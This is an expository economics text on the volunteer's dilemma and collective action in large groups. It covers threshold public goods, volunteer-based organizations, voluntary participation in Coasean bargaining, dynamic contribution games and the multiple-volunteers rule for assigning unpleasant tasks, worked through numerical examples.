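The outcome depends on how fast the threshold m grows with the group size n. If m grows more slowly than n^(2/3), meaning that m/n^(2/3) tends to zero, an unorganized group in its best equilibrium succeeds with probability approaching one. If m grows faster than n^(2/3), the probability of success approaches zero under every honest and obedient mechanism, meaning a scheme without transfers or force in which members report their costs truthfully and then follow the recommendation they receive. By the revelation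 principle, this covers anything an organization could do by asking questions and making recommendations. Both results hold for any benefit v below the highest possible cost and any cost distribution with a positive, bounded density.

A threshold of √n grows slowly enough that larger groups succeed more often. With v = 0.8 and uniform costs, an unorganized group of 100 that needs 10 active members succeeds 58 percent of the time. The success rate rises to 92 percent for a group of 10,000 that needs 100, and to 98 percent for a group of a million that needs 1,000. Large groups can therefore do well without Olson's selective incentives.

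A threshold proportional to n grows too fast for large groups to succeed, and so does a threshold of n^0.8, even though the required share then falls towards zero. Increasing returns are therefore not enough by themselves. The share has to more than halve each time the group becomes eight times as large.

### Where the exponent comes from

If m of a group's n members must contribute, an unorganized group has enough contributors on average only if F(c*), the share of members with costs below the cutoff c*, is at least m/n. When m/n is small, the group needs only the members with the lowest costs. For costs near zero, F(c) is about f(0) × c, where f(0) is the density of costs at zero. With costs uniform between 0 and 1, f(0) is 1, so the cutoff has to reach about m/n. If 5 percent of the members must contribute, the highest cost among them is about 0.05.

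The cutoff equals v times the chance that exactly m − 1 others act, which is highest when m − 1 is also the average number. But the actual number varies around that average by roughly √m, so the probability is spread over something like √m different numbers, and each of them gets about 1/√m. Stirling's formula, a standard approximation for factorials, gives the more exact figure of 1/√(2πm) when m is a small share of n. The group can find enough contributors only if

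v/√(2πm) ≥ m/(f(0) × n), which means m ≤ [f(0) × v/√(2π)]^(2/3) × n^(2/3).

With v = 0.8 and uniform costs, the expression in brackets is 0.8/2.507 = 0.319, and raising it to the power 2/3 gives 0.467. A group of 1,000 can therefore find about 47 contributors (4.7 percent of its members), and a group of a million can find about 4,700 (0.47 percent). The exact cutoff equation gives 48 and 4,678. At these limits the average number of contributors is about m, so the group succeeds roughly half the time.

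Success is worth 800,000 in total to the million people, while the 4,700 contributors, whose individual costs range from 0 to about 0.0047, bear a total cost of only about 11. If success required twice as many contributors, their contributions would cost only about 44 in total, but nobody would contribute.

Below the limit, the equilibrium cutoff is above m/n. As the group grows, the average number of contributors beyond the required m becomes large compared with the random variation, so success becomes nearly certain. Above the limit, no cutoff as high as m/n is an equilibrium. At any lower cutoff the group usually falls short of m, so each member is pivotal too rarely to justify even that cutoff. Participation therefore collapses at a finite group size, as it did with the six neighbours who needed four workers, and from then on the chance of success is exactly zero.

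Xi and Xie's √n dividing line for groups with payments applies to the total cost of the good, whereas the two-thirds limit in the threshold model applies to the number of contributors. At that limit, the total cost that contributors bear grows only in proportion to n^(1/3), because a larger group can draw on people with lower costs. The higher exponent of two-thirds therefore does not mean that groups without payments can cover a higher total cost.

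### Why the best organization meets the same limit

A VBO removes the risk of wasted work, and this raises the cutoff. Volunteers have to act only if at least m people volunteer, and any one volunteer's answer changes the outcome only if there are exactly m. Battaglini and Palfrey write the resulting cutoff as a ratio of sums, which simplifies to

c* = v × (the probability of exactly m volunteers, given that there are at least m).

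For the three neighbours, this gives a cutoff of 0.56, so at least two of them volunteer 59 percent of the time.

If the average number of volunteers equals the threshold m, the group succeeds about half the time. Conditioning on success therefore doubles the probability of exactly m volunteers, from 1/√(2πm) to 2/√(2πm). As a result, a VBO of 1,000 people can meet a threshold of about 74 with even odds, compared with 47 for an unorganized group. But the probability still shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so the threshold a VBO can meet still grows only as the 2/3 power of group size.

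Above the limit, a VBO keeps some volunteers only because success is rare. A group that seldom reaches the threshold will usually have exactly the number of volunteers it needs when it does, so each volunteer is likely to be pivotal when they have to act. With uniform costs and a small required share, the average number of volunteers falls short of the threshold m by about m²/(vn), while the actual number varies around that average by only about √m. When m grows faster than n^(2/3), the shortfall grows faster than the variation, and the chance of success goes to zero.

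The organization could try to make its members pivotal more often by requiring k volunteers when the job takes only m. Each volunteer would be less likely to have to work, which multiplies the cutoff by k/m. But the group would also need k/m times as many volunteers, and the chance of having exactly k of them shrinks like 1/√k. To have a reasonable chance of success, the group now needs m√k, instead of m√m, to stay below a fixed multiple of vn, which is harder the larger k is.

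The organization could also ask members for their exact costs. But in a large group, one report hardly changes the chance of success, so members who could avoid work by reporting a higher cost would do so. To get honest reports, the organization has to give volunteers with different costs almost the same chance of having to work, so the extra detail is nearly useless. Battaglini and Palfrey use this to prove that the best mechanism of any kind yields the same welfare in the large-group limit as the best one that asks only for a yes or a no. They then apply the argument about pivotal volunteers to the yes-or-no mechanisms.

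### What an organization adds in groups of ordinary size

Real groups are finite, and an organization can matter a great deal in groups too small for the limit to be a good approximation. The table shows the chance of success for 1,000 people with v = 0.8 and uniform costs.

| Active members needed | Unorganized group | VBO |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 87% | 91% |
| 50 | 0% | 73% |
| 100 | 0% | 30% |
| 200 | 0% | 0.5% |

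A VBO helps a lot when the group needs between 25 and 200 people, a range where an unorganized group is certain to fail. A group that needs only 25 hardly needs an organization, and a VBO barely helps one that needs 200.

Battaglini and Palfrey give an example with the same benefit and costs and a threshold of 0.2 × n^0.85, so a group of 200 needs about 18 people and a group of 10,000 about 500. Without an organization, the chance of success is exactly zero for groups of 200 or more. With a VBO, it stays above 20 percent past 10,000 members. The same equation gives less than 2 percent for a group of 100,000, so the example supports their claim that a VBO can be effective with thousands of members, but not with many more.

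They also prove that the VBO's chance of success declines more slowly than exponentially: for any rate g > 0, the ratio of that chance to e^(−gn) grows without bound as n increases. They state this for every threshold that grows faster than n^(2/3), but their proof relies on the share of volunteers catching up with the required share, which happens only under increasing returns.

The path-clearing group shows what happens under constant returns. The last column gives the ceiling that the group could reach if costs were visible.

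| Neighbours | Workers needed | Unorganized group | VBO | Visible costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 32% | 59% | 90% |
| 6 | 4 | 0% | 39% | 90% |
| 12 | 8 | 0% | 19% | 93% |
| 30 | 20 | 0% | 3% | 97% |

When the group doubles from three to six, the VBO's chance of success falls from 59 to 39 percent, and the unorganized group's falls to zero. The share of neighbours who volunteer declines from 56 percent in the smallest group towards 46 percent in very large ones, but the job always requires 67 percent. Because the share stays below that requirement, the VBO's chance of success falls exponentially with group size here. If costs were visible, success would become more likely in larger groups, because 80 percent of people have costs below 0.8 and a large group can count on having enough of them. The decline therefore comes from members' ability to hide their costs.

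### The draft and the case for coercion

A random draft that members must obey always succeeds if v exceeds m/n, whatever the group's size. All four groups in the table meet this condition, as does every sufficiently large group under increasing returns. The draft does better than a VBO only because members can't refuse to work. When 20 of the 30 neighbours have to work, on average four of those picked have costs above 0.8 and would rather let the job fail.

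Battaglini and Palfrey conclude that extremely large societies need an institution with coercive powers, such as a government, unless the free-rider problem is so mild that they need no organization at all. The coercion can be quite limited, since members would agree to the draft in advance and the group would only have to enforce that agreement.

The case for coercion also depends on some members having costs above v. When v is at least 1, no member does, and the draft works by consent, although unorganized groups still fail above the two-thirds limit. The change at v = 1 is abrupt. If v is 0.99, only one member in a hundred has a cost above v, but any member could claim to have such a cost, so very large groups fail again.

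Splitting the work into smaller shares can have the same effect as raising v. Suppose a fifth of the members must each give a day, at a cost of up to 1. The organizer could instead pick two fifths of the members to give half a day each. If half a day costs half as much, nobody's cost exceeds 0.5, so with v = 0.8 nobody picked will refuse. The path-clearing group is too small for this, because it would need four half-shares from three neighbours. Battaglini and Palfrey add that economies of scale often make small shares impractical.

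### When groups choose to organize

Battaglini and Palfrey ask when organizing is worth the effort for a group. Members decide before they learn their own contribution costs. They form a VBO if it raises the expected payoff per member by more than the organizing cost per member. The model assumes that this organizing cost per member stays above some positive level however large the group becomes.

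In very large groups the gain from a VBO disappears on both sides of the two-thirds rule, because the group succeeds anyway if the threshold grows slowly and fails anyway if it grows quickly. Beyond a certain size, therefore, no group organizes. For the path-clearing group, the gain per head is 0.18 with three neighbours, 0.24 with six, 0.12 with twelve and 0.02 with thirty. If organizing costs 0.15 per head, the groups of three and six will organize and the larger ones will not. At a cost of 0.20, only the group of six will, because three neighbours do fairly well without a VBO.

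Once a group is large enough, the gain from organizing also rises with the benefit v, so the group organizes only if v exceeds some minimum. At a cost of 0.15 per head, that minimum is about 0.67 for six neighbours and about 0.85 for twelve.

Battaglini and Palfrey use these results to explain why Olson saw a divide between effective small groups and ineffective large ones. A slightly larger group with a VBO is only slightly less likely to succeed. But when a group becomes too large for organizing to be worth the cost, its chance of success can drop at once from the VBO's level to that of an unorganized group. At a cost of 0.15, six neighbours succeed 39 percent of the time and twelve never do. The size limit would not follow if the cost per head shrank towards zero as the group grew, as it might for a group that can organize through a single website.

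### Free riding on the agreement itself

Even if an organization is worth its cost, somebody has to set it up. In one version of Battaglini and Palfrey's model, any of several leaders could pay the whole set-up cost, but each would prefer that another did, so founding the organization is itself a volunteer's dilemma.

Coase's theorem about costless bargaining requires that bargaining be truly voluntary. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (1997, journal version 2000), Dixit and Olson argue that people must therefore first be free to decide individually whether to take part. Only those who take part then bargain. Unlike under the interim participation constraint, people who stay out still enjoy whatever the others produce.

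Suppose each of the three neighbours has a cost of 0.3, and everyone knows it. They decide separately whether to come to a meeting. If at least two come, those present have the path cleared and split the cost of 0.6 equally. If only two come, each of them ends up with 0.5, and the one who stayed away has 0.8. If the third came too, all three would have 0.6, so the third does better to stay away.

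An efficient equilibrium exists in which exactly two neighbours come, but nothing determines which two. If all the neighbours come with the same probability, each comes 83 percent of the time and they clear the path 93 percent of the time. The 83 percent comes from the same equation as for the VBO, with the known cost in place of the cutoff: the probability that exactly m people come, given that at least m do, must equal 0.3/0.8. When the group and the number of people needed grow in proportion, the chance of success falls to 81 percent with six neighbours, 64 percent with twelve and 33 percent with thirty. Agreements can therefore fail in large groups even when costs are known.

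In their public-goods model, Dixit and Olson found outcomes that ranged from extremely inefficient to fully efficient. Even very small transaction costs eliminated the efficient equilibrium. They also outlined a form of coercion that would restore efficiency.

Ellingsen and Paltseva's *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (2011) describes two objections that a defender of Coase might raise. The first is that the theorem assumes well-defined property rights, and nobody can have the right to exclude others from a good that reaches everyone. The second is that efficient equilibria exist, so it is unclear why people who can talk would not coordinate on one of them.

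They answer with an example in which owners can exclude others and no pure-strategy equilibrium is efficient. Two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good cable together, each gains 8. If one family instead refuses to join the purchase and bargains for access afterwards, the two will split the value of its access equally. The other family then does best to buy the poor cable, for a gain of 20 − 25 + 10 = 5. The family that refused gains 10, which is more than the 8 it would have gained by joining.

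The loss is small, since the families together gain 15 instead of a possible 16. The example also assumes that a family staying out of the purchase cannot make its own offer at that stage, which Ellingsen and Paltseva call debatable. In a later paper, *Confining the Coase Theorem*, they find that under an equilibrium condition they call consistency, two parties always reach an efficient outcome, whether or not they can refuse to negotiate. With more than two parties and voluntary participation, every consistent equilibrium can be inefficient.

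In *Comparison of the voluntary contribution and Pareto-efficient mechanisms under voluntary participation*, Wakayama and Yamato (2023) consider a scheme that would be efficient if everyone joined, but that anyone can stay out of. Once some people stay out, each additional person lowers the probability that any given person joins. Simple voluntary contributions, which are inefficient when everybody must take part, can then give people more of the good and a higher payoff because more people take part. Wakayama and Yamato also report that Hong and Lim found support for Dixit and Olson's simulations in 2016, in theory and in the laboratory.

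A VBO largely avoids this difficulty once it exists, because it requires nothing of members who decline to volunteer. Staying out is therefore no better than joining and declining. The problem returns if members have to share the cost of running it.

### If nobody's cost is close to zero, or some people enjoy the work

The two-thirds rule assumes that costs close to zero are reasonably common. When they are rarer, large groups find fewer contributors. If F(c) = c² instead of c, only one person in 10,000 has a cost below 0.01, rather than one in 100. By the same calculation, an unorganized group can then find only about 0.32√n contributors, or about 320 people out of a million instead of 4,700. Battaglini and Palfrey note that success below the two-thirds limit may depend on how quickly the density of costs vanishes near zero. Failure above the limit does not depend on this.

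If the lowest possible cost is above zero, the number of contributors stops growing. With v = 0.8 and a lowest cost of 0.1, a person contributes only if they have at least a one-in-eight chance of being pivotal. Nöldeke and Peña give a formula for the highest pivotal probability that a very large group can sustain at each threshold, and this probability drops below one in eight when the threshold passes 11. An unorganized group of a million could then find 11 contributors but not 12. A VBO would do better, succeeding about 25 percent of the time when it needed 100 volunteers, but it too would fail if the threshold kept growing.

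The opposite happens if some people like to contribute, so that their costs are negative. They contribute whatever others do. Under increasing returns, the required share eventually falls below the share of such people as the group grows, and the group then succeeds with or without an organization. If 1 percent of a million people enjoy the work, 10,000 will turn up, more than twice as many as self-interest alone could produce. The exception is a group in which their share also shrinks with size and stays below the required share.

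Under constant returns, the results for honest and obedient mechanisms hardly change as long as the people who enjoy contributing are fewer than the required share. Their number has to be measured, and it varies with the task. In the German experiment with online workers, 27 percent did the second round unpaid. If that many people would do a job for its own sake, a large group could reliably reach any threshold safely below 27 percent of its members.

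## Contributions spread over time

So far, the members have had one chance to act. But if nobody clears the path today, the neighbours can still clear it tomorrow, after seeing who turned up. Waiting might therefore partly replace an organizer, since it reveals who is willing to help, but it also gives each member a reason to let others go first.

### Waiting for one volunteer

*Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) studies a volunteer's dilemma in which costs are private and anyone can volunteer at any time. Economists call such a waiting contest a war of attrition.

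Suppose v is 0.8 and costs are uniformly distributed, as before, and each day of delay reduces the value of all later payoffs by 1 percent. A member with a cost of 0.1 would get 0.7 by volunteering now, so she loses 0.007 by waiting a day. She saves 0.1 if somebody else volunteers that day, so waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of that is at least 7 percent. A member with a cost of 0.4 loses 0.004 by waiting a day and may save 0.4, so a chance of 1 percent is enough. Members with low costs lose more by waiting and have less to save, so they volunteer sooner. In equilibrium, the member with the lowest cost therefore always volunteers first. In *Volunteering and the Strategic Value of Ignorance*, Morath (2011) calls Bliss and Nalebuff's equilibrium efficient in this sense, although the group still loses by waiting.

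A member with cost c holds out until the daily loss from waiting equals the expected saving. With n members and a discount rate of γ, that takes

T(c) = [(n − 1)/γ] × ∫ x f(x) / [(v − x)(1 − F(x))] dx, with x running from 0 to c.

The table applies this formula to the example.

| People in the group | How long a member with a cost of 0.1 holds out | Median wait until somebody volunteers |
|---|---|---|
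| 2 | 0.7 days | 9 days |
| 3 | 1.5 days | 7.5 days |
| 10 | 6.6 days | 2.8 days |
| 100 | 72 days | 0.3 days |

A member with a given cost waits longer in a larger group, because more people might volunteer first. This waiting time is proportional to n − 1 and, for low costs, roughly to the square of the member's cost. But a larger group probably includes someone with a lower cost, and the lowest cost falls roughly in proportion to 1/n. The delay before someone volunteers therefore also shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, and approaches zero in very large groups.

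Greater patience does not raise welfare, because if people discounted delay at half the rate, they would all wait twice as long and the loss would be the same. For three neighbours who need one of them to do a job, average welfare is 0.58 per head at any discount rate. It would be 0.52 if they had only one chance to act, and 0.72 if the neighbour with the lowest cost did the job immediately.

Morath considers two people who face a time limit, after which one of them, picked at random, has to do the job. As the limit approaches, both prefer to wait for the draw, because it halves their expected cost of doing the job. If waiting costs 0.01 a day, someone with a cost of 0.4 never volunteers in the last 20 days. With a short time limit, not knowing one's own cost can also be an advantage. If one person has visibly not found out their cost, the other expects them to wait for the draw, and so may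 volunteer at once on learning that their own cost is low.

### Delay when everyone knows the costs

Most research on contributions over time assumes that members know one another's costs and benefits. In *Joint Projects Without Commitment* (1991), Admati and Perry let two people take turns contributing until the total reaches a threshold. They found that there is usually delay and that the outcome is efficient only under demanding conditions. Marx and Matthews, in *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project* (2000), let everyone contribute in every period. There is still delay, but if completing the project brings a jump in benefits, as in the threshold model, there are generally equilibria in which the group finishes it.

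*The Free Rider Problem: a Dynamic Analysis* (Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, 2012) studies a durable good that group members build up over time, such as a stock of equipment. Groups can settle at a stock that is too small, but the largest stock they can sustain approaches the efficient one as members become more patient. In this literature, free riding typically makes groups finish late or invest too little.

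### When costs are private and the group needs several people

*Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) extends the threshold model to an unlimited number of periods. In each period, members who have not yet contributed decide simultaneously whether to do so. Contributions are public and irreversible, and contributors bear their cost immediately. The game ends once m members have contributed, and everyone gets v. Payoffs are discounted by a factor δ for each period of delay. One example is an international agreement that takes effect once enough countries have ratified it. Countries took 810 days on average to ratify the 1992 United Nations climate convention.

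When one volunteer is enough, the equilibrium is a discrete version of the war of attrition. If q is the probability that none of the others volunteers in the current period, the cutoff is

c = v × (1 − δ)q / (1 − δq).

If nobody volunteers in a period, everyone learns that no one's cost is below that period's cutoff, and the cutoff rises. For three neighbours who need one worker, with v = 0.8 and δ = 0.9, the cutoff is 0.16 in the first period, 0.24 in the second and 0.30 in the third, and it approaches 0.8. Someone therefore volunteers eventually if anyone's cost is below 0.8, which is true 99 percent of the time. If the neighbours had only one chance, the cutoff would be 0.34 and someone would volunteer 72 percent of the time. With unlimited chances, the probability that someone has volunteered doesn't pass 72 percent until the fifth period.

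A period without contributions does more harm when the group needs more than one contributor. Members learn that the others' costs are higher than they had thought, and the group is no closer to its goal. A contribution has the opposite effect, because the group then needs fewer further contributors. Contributions can stop for good if the next contributor cannot count on enough others to follow. Let l be the lowest cost that anyone who has not contributed might still have, and let Q be the expected value of later success to a member who contributes now when nobody else does. If δQ ≤ l, it is an equilibrium for everyone to give up.

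Battaglini and Palfrey prove that if v is below the highest possible cost and the group needs more than one member but not all of them, every equilibrium has some chance of success and some chance of stopping too early. Success is always possible because a group that is one person short may well find that person, so when it is two short, a member with a cost close to zero has a reason to contribute. The same reasoning extends to any number. Six neighbours who need four workers will sometimes succeed, even though they never try when they have only one chance.

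Contributions may stop because the cutoff cannot keep rising towards v while nobody contributes. If it did, everyone would eventually know that all the remaining costs were close to v. A member who then contributed alone would pay almost v at once and probably wait a long time for the others, who would gain almost nothing by following.

### Two days to clear the path

Suppose the three neighbours, who need two workers and value success at 0.8, have Saturday and Sunday to clear the path. There is no penalty for waiting until Sunday, and work done on Saturday still counts on Sunday. Let a be Saturday's cutoff.

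If exactly one neighbour works on Saturday, the other two know on Sunday that one more worker is enough and that both their costs are above a. Their cutoff b equals 0.8 times the probability that the other stays at home:

b = 0.8(1 − b)/(1 − a), which gives b = 0.8/(1.8 − a).

If nobody works on Saturday, the group still needs two workers, and for any a above 0.07 no Sunday cutoff is an equilibrium. For example, if a is 0.34 and the others work on Sunday whenever their cost is at most 0.4, each of them works only 9 percent of the time. A neighbour is then pivotal 17 percent of the time, which justifies a cost of up to 0.14, and nobody's cost is that low.

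On Saturday, a neighbour with a cost of exactly a must be indifferent between working and waiting. If exactly one of the others works, it makes no difference, since this neighbour would otherwise finish the job on Sunday at the same cost. If both others work, going wastes a. If neither does, going starts the job, and the others finish it on Sunday with probability S = 1 − [(1 − b)/(1 − a)]². The gain and the loss balance when

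(1 − a)² × (0.8S − a) = a² × a.

The solution is a = 0.34, with b = 0.55 and S = 0.53. The neighbours clear the path 50 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent when they have only one day. In 21 percent of cases one neighbour works on Saturday and nobody finishes the job. In the other 29 percent nobody works on either day.

Ana, Ben and Cora have costs of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. If they had only one day, the cutoff would be 0.375, so only Ana would work and her effort would be wasted. With two days, Ana starts the job on Saturday and Ben finishes it on Sunday. But if Ana's cost were 0.35, nobody would work on Saturday and all three would then give up, even though each would gain by working if one other person did too. When nobody works on Saturday, there is a 78 percent chance that at least two of the neighbours have costs below 0.8.

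### Removing the deadline

The equilibrium with no time limit is hard to calculate for most groups but manageable for three neighbours who can act at any moment and discount future payoffs at a constant rate. As long as nobody starts, the cost cutoff for starting rises towards 0.40 but never passes it. A neighbour who started at that point could expect only about 0.40 from the others finishing the job, which would not cover a higher cost. In 21 percent of cases all three have costs above this limit, and nobody ever starts. If somebody starts, the other two are in a war of attrition, and one of them finishes the job unless both have costs above 0.8. At a discount rate of 1 percent a day, Ana would start within a day and Ben would follow about three weeks later.

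| How the three neighbours decide | Chance of success | Welfare per head |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 32% | 0.18 |
| Two days, waiting is free | 50% | 0.30 |
| No deadline, waiting is costly | 74% | 0.29 |
| Volunteer-based organization (VBO) | 59% | 0.36 |

Without a deadline, the neighbours eventually clear the path more often than with a VBO, but they are worse off on average because they often clear it late. A VBO also spares volunteers from working when too few people are willing, whereas someone who starts the job alone works before knowing whether anyone will finish it.

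However, nobody has to set up or run the waiting. A VBO adds only 0.07 per head if the neighbours can wait for one another, compared with 0.18 if they have a single chance to act.

According to *Collective Procrastination and Protest Cycles*, having more chances to protest can delay action and leave citizens worse off, because those who expect a protest tomorrow have less reason to join one today.

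A higher benefit makes stopping less likely, but Battaglini and Palfrey show that success is certain in every equilibrium only once v passes a threshold above the highest possible cost. They put that threshold at no less than twice the highest cost, but for the three neighbours with no deadline it is about 1.7 times. Battaglini and Palfrey assume that a member who has already contributed can expect no more than the remaining member with the lowest cost gets. But that member has to end the wait by contributing, while someone who has already contributed gets the benefit whichever of the others supplies what is still needed.

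### Instant success or failure in large groups

Spreading contributions over time does not change the critical growth rate of the threshold m, which is n^(2/3) for a group of n members. If m grows more slowly than this, the probability of success in the first period approaches one in some equilibria as n grows. If m grows faster, every member's expected payoff approaches zero in every equilibrium, however patient the members are and however often they can act.

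Below the limit, the result shows only that a good equilibrium exists. When periods are far apart, a group of any size can also have equilibria in which success is very unlikely, even if the threshold does not grow.

Above the limit, the proof shows that an organizer could reproduce any equilibrium of the dynamic game in a single round. The members report their costs in confidence, and the organizer works through the dynamic game on paper:

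1. The organizer puts everyone whose reported cost is below the first-period cutoff on a list of people to be asked to act.
2. If the list has at least m names, the process ends.
3. Otherwise, the organizer stops with probability 1 − δ. With probability δ, the organizer moves on to the next period's cutoff, which depends on how many people are already on the list, and adds the members whose costs fall below it.
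4. When the process ends, the organizer asks everyone on the list to act, even if there are too few of them to succeed.

Random stopping replaces discounting. If δ is 0.9, success in the third period of the dynamic game is worth 0.81 times as much as immediate success. In the organizer's version, a group that would have succeeded in the third period gets that far with probability 0.81 and then succeeds without delay. The same holds for costs, so every member has the same expected payoff in both versions.

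Members have no reason to lie or disobey. A member who is asked to contribute learns only that the simulated game reached a point at which they would have chosen to contribute. A member who misreports their cost contributes when someone with the reported cost would, which they could already have done in the dynamic game. The scheme is therefore an honest and obedient mechanism, so the best such mechanism gives members at least as high an average payoff as any equilibrium of the dynamic game. Battaglini and Palfrey had already proved that the best mechanism's payoff goes to zero above the two-thirds limit.

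In groups of every size, giving members more time can never produce higher discounted payoffs than the best organizer who relies on consent. Because delay lowers these payoffs, the three neighbours can eventually succeed more often by waiting than with a VBO and still be worse off.

Battaglini and Palfrey also tested whether a large group could discourage procrastination by committing to a deadline. If the required share is fixed, then under any given deadline nobody in a large enough group contributes, not even members whose costs are close to zero. Few people would contribute in any one period, so the group would be too far from its goal when the deadline came. Members foresee that nobody will contribute in the last period, which removes the reason to contribute in the period before, and so on back to the start. Without a deadline, the group keeps some chance of success, though in a very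 large group that chance is worth almost nothing.

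## Designs without money for tasks that must be done and goods that can be withheld

The result that large groups fail above the two-thirds limit assumes that the group can end up without the good and that nobody can be kept from enjoying it. Dropping either assumption gives an organizer with no money another way to get honest answers.

### Choosing one person for an unpleasant job

Some jobs have to be done by somebody, such as chairing a university department or dealing with an angry customer in a shop. Goldlücke and Tröger (2026), in *The multiple-volunteers principle*, study how a group should choose one person for such a job when nobody wants it and nobody can be paid for it.

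In Goldlücke and Tröger's model, a member's private type t is the payoff that member gets from doing the job. Types are independent draws from a known distribution with mean t̄ and highest value t_H. If a member with type t does the job, everyone else gets αt + β, where the positive number α measures how much the others are affected by who does it. They assume that αt + β is greater than t for every type, so each member would rather have someone of the same type do the job than do it themselves.

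The model has two main interpretations. In the first, members differ in ability, everyone enjoys the quality of the work, and the person doing it also bears a cost of β (with α = 1). In the second, members differ in cost and are slightly altruistic, and α is the weight they give to someone else's cost (with β = 0).

The group can make whoever it picks do the job, so the rule doesn't have to give that person a reason to obey. The natural benchmark is to draft one person at random. If α were zero, no rule could improve on this draft. Members would care only about their own chance of having to do the job, so they would all give whichever answer made that chance smallest, and their answers would reveal nothing about their types.

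If α is positive, the group can ask for volunteers. Under a rule with threshold i, a randomly chosen volunteer does the job if at least i people volunteer. Otherwise, a randomly chosen non-volunteer does it.

### Why two volunteers can be better than one

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cora must send one person to negotiate with the town council about their path. Each person's skill is uniform between 0 and 1 and known only to that person. All three get a benefit equal to the negotiator's skill, and the negotiator bears a cost of 1. The negotiator's payoff is therefore uniform between −1 and 0, and each of the others gets 1 more, so α and β are both 1.

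If the group asks for just one volunteer, and drafts someone at random when there is none, nobody volunteers, because even a neighbour with a skill of 1 gets 0 by negotiating, compared with 0.5 on average when somebody else does it. In general, asking for one volunteer improves on the draft only if the best-suited member would rather do the job than leave it to an average member, that is, if αt̄ + β is less than t_H.

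Now suppose the group asks for two volunteers, although it needs only one negotiator. In equilibrium, each neighbour volunteers if their skill is above 0.39, which happens 61 percent of the time. The table shows how the outcome depends on whether Ana volunteers.

| Volunteers among Ben and Cora | Probability | If Ana volunteers | If Ana does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | Ben or Cora goes | Any of the three goes |
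| One | 48% | Ana or the other volunteer goes | Ana or the other non-volunteer goes |
| Both | 37% | Any of the three goes | Ben or Cora goes |

In the middle row, Ana has a one-half chance of having to go whether or not she volunteers. Volunteering ensures that if she doesn't go, the negotiator is a volunteer, with an average skill of 0.70, instead of a non-volunteer, with an average skill of 0.20. In the top row, volunteering gets her out of the job. Volunteering increases her chance of having to go only in the bottom row. Overall, it raises that chance from 29 to 36 percent, which a skilled neighbour will accept to get a better negotiator.

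The negotiator's average skill is 0.53, compared with 0.50 under a random draft and 0.75 if the most skilled neighbour always went. The improvement over the random draft is small, but every type gains. Neighbours near the cutoff gain about 0.017, and those with the highest or lowest skill gain about 0.034.

Every type gains, and the general proof is short. If Ana ignored her own skill and volunteered at random 61 percent of the time, she would have to go one third of the time, as in a draft. When someone else went, the negotiator would be better than average, because volunteers do the job more often than their numbers alone would imply. Ana can therefore do better than in a draft without using what she knows about herself, and her best strategy is at least as good. Goldlücke and Tröger prove that an equilibrium of this kind exists for every whole-number threshold from 2 to n − 1, however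 high the cost of the job and however small α is.

In 28 percent of cases exactly one neighbour volunteers, and under the rule the group must then send one of the other two, although everyone knows that the volunteer would be better. If the neighbours expected the group to relent and send the lone volunteer, asking for two volunteers would be no different from asking for one. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Multiple-Volunteers Principle for Assigning Unpleasant and Pleasant Tasks*, Goldlücke and Tröger (2023) argue that the group's commitment to the rule is easier to believe when the job cannot wait, since renegotiation usually takes time.

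### How many volunteers to ask for

In a very large group, only members with types close to t_H volunteer. Suppose volunteers are rare, and consider one of these members. Another volunteer matters only if exactly i − 1 others have come forward. Volunteering then replaces an average performer with one of the best, which is worth α(t_H − t̄) to this member. It also brings a 1/i chance of having to do the job, which is worse by αt_H + β − t_H than having an equally good person do it. Volunteering is therefore worthwhile if

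i > (αt_H + β − t_H) / [α(t_H − t̄)].

In the negotiation example, t_H is 0 and t̄ is −0.5, so the right-hand side is 1/0.5 = 2. The threshold must be at least 3 for the gain to persist in the limit. A threshold of 2 still helps every finite group, but the gain shrinks as the group grows. Average skill is 0.54 with ten people, 0.51 with a hundred, and 0.50 in the limit.

For the altruistic interpretation, suppose costs are uniform between 0.2 and 1 and members weigh someone else's cost one tenth as much as their own. The right-hand side is then 4.5, so a very large group should ask for at least five volunteers. If the weight were one hundredth, the group should ask for at least 50.

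Higher thresholds work even better in large groups. If a very large group of potential negotiators asks for 3 volunteers, the average skill is 0.59, and it rises to 0.70 with a threshold of 5, 0.81 with 10 and 0.95 with 100. When there are about as many volunteers as the rule requires, the probability that one more volunteer makes the difference falls like 1/√i as the threshold i rises. But each volunteer's chance of having to do the job falls faster, like 1/i, so the average number of volunteers rises above the threshold. With a threshold of 100, the average is about 113, and the group finds enough volunteers 90 percent of the time.

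A group of ordinary size cannot set the threshold that high, because reaching it would require accepting less skilled volunteers. The table gives the best whole-number threshold for the negotiation example, in the equilibrium with the most volunteers.

| People in the group | Volunteers to ask for | Average skill of the negotiator | Average skill of the most skilled member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
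| 10 | 4 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| 100 | About 15 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | About 60 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Goldlücke and Tröger prove that with a suitable threshold, the performer's expected type approaches t_H as the group grows. They describe this as essentially the opposite of Olson's conjecture, since a large group can organize volunteering more efficiently than a small one. The job gets done in any case, so the group only has to find the right person, and a larger group has more good candidates.

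They also prove that for three or more people, a rule of this form is the best rule that offers two answers and treats everyone alike. The best rule may have to choose at random between thresholds of i and i + 1.

### Weak points of the rule

A rule that allowed more than two answers could do better, but without payments it could not always pick the best person. With payments, the neighbours could reimburse the negotiator's cost of 1. All three would then want the most skilled person to go and would have no reason to lie.

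Honesty is also best only on average. Ana, for example, regrets volunteering if she learns that Ben and Cora are both more skilled and also volunteered. Random assignment is the only rule that would leave members content with their answers whatever they later learned about the others' types.

The neighbours may also settle on a worse equilibrium. Suppose Ana always volunteers and the other two never do. With Ana as the only volunteer, Ben or Cora has to go. If Ben volunteered too, his chance of going would still be one-half, and the person going in his place would be Ana, whose average skill is no higher than Cora's. Nobody gains by changing their answer, yet the rule selects no better than a draft. Goldlücke and Tröger set such cases aside because members in identical positions would find it hard to coordinate on different roles.

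Asking people one after another can help or hurt. With two people and a very small cost, it improves the selection because the second person can use the first person's answer. But if three people answer in turn under a threshold of 2 and the cost of negotiating is above 3, the first always declines and the other two always volunteer, whatever their skills, so the first avoids the job and the answers give no information about skill.

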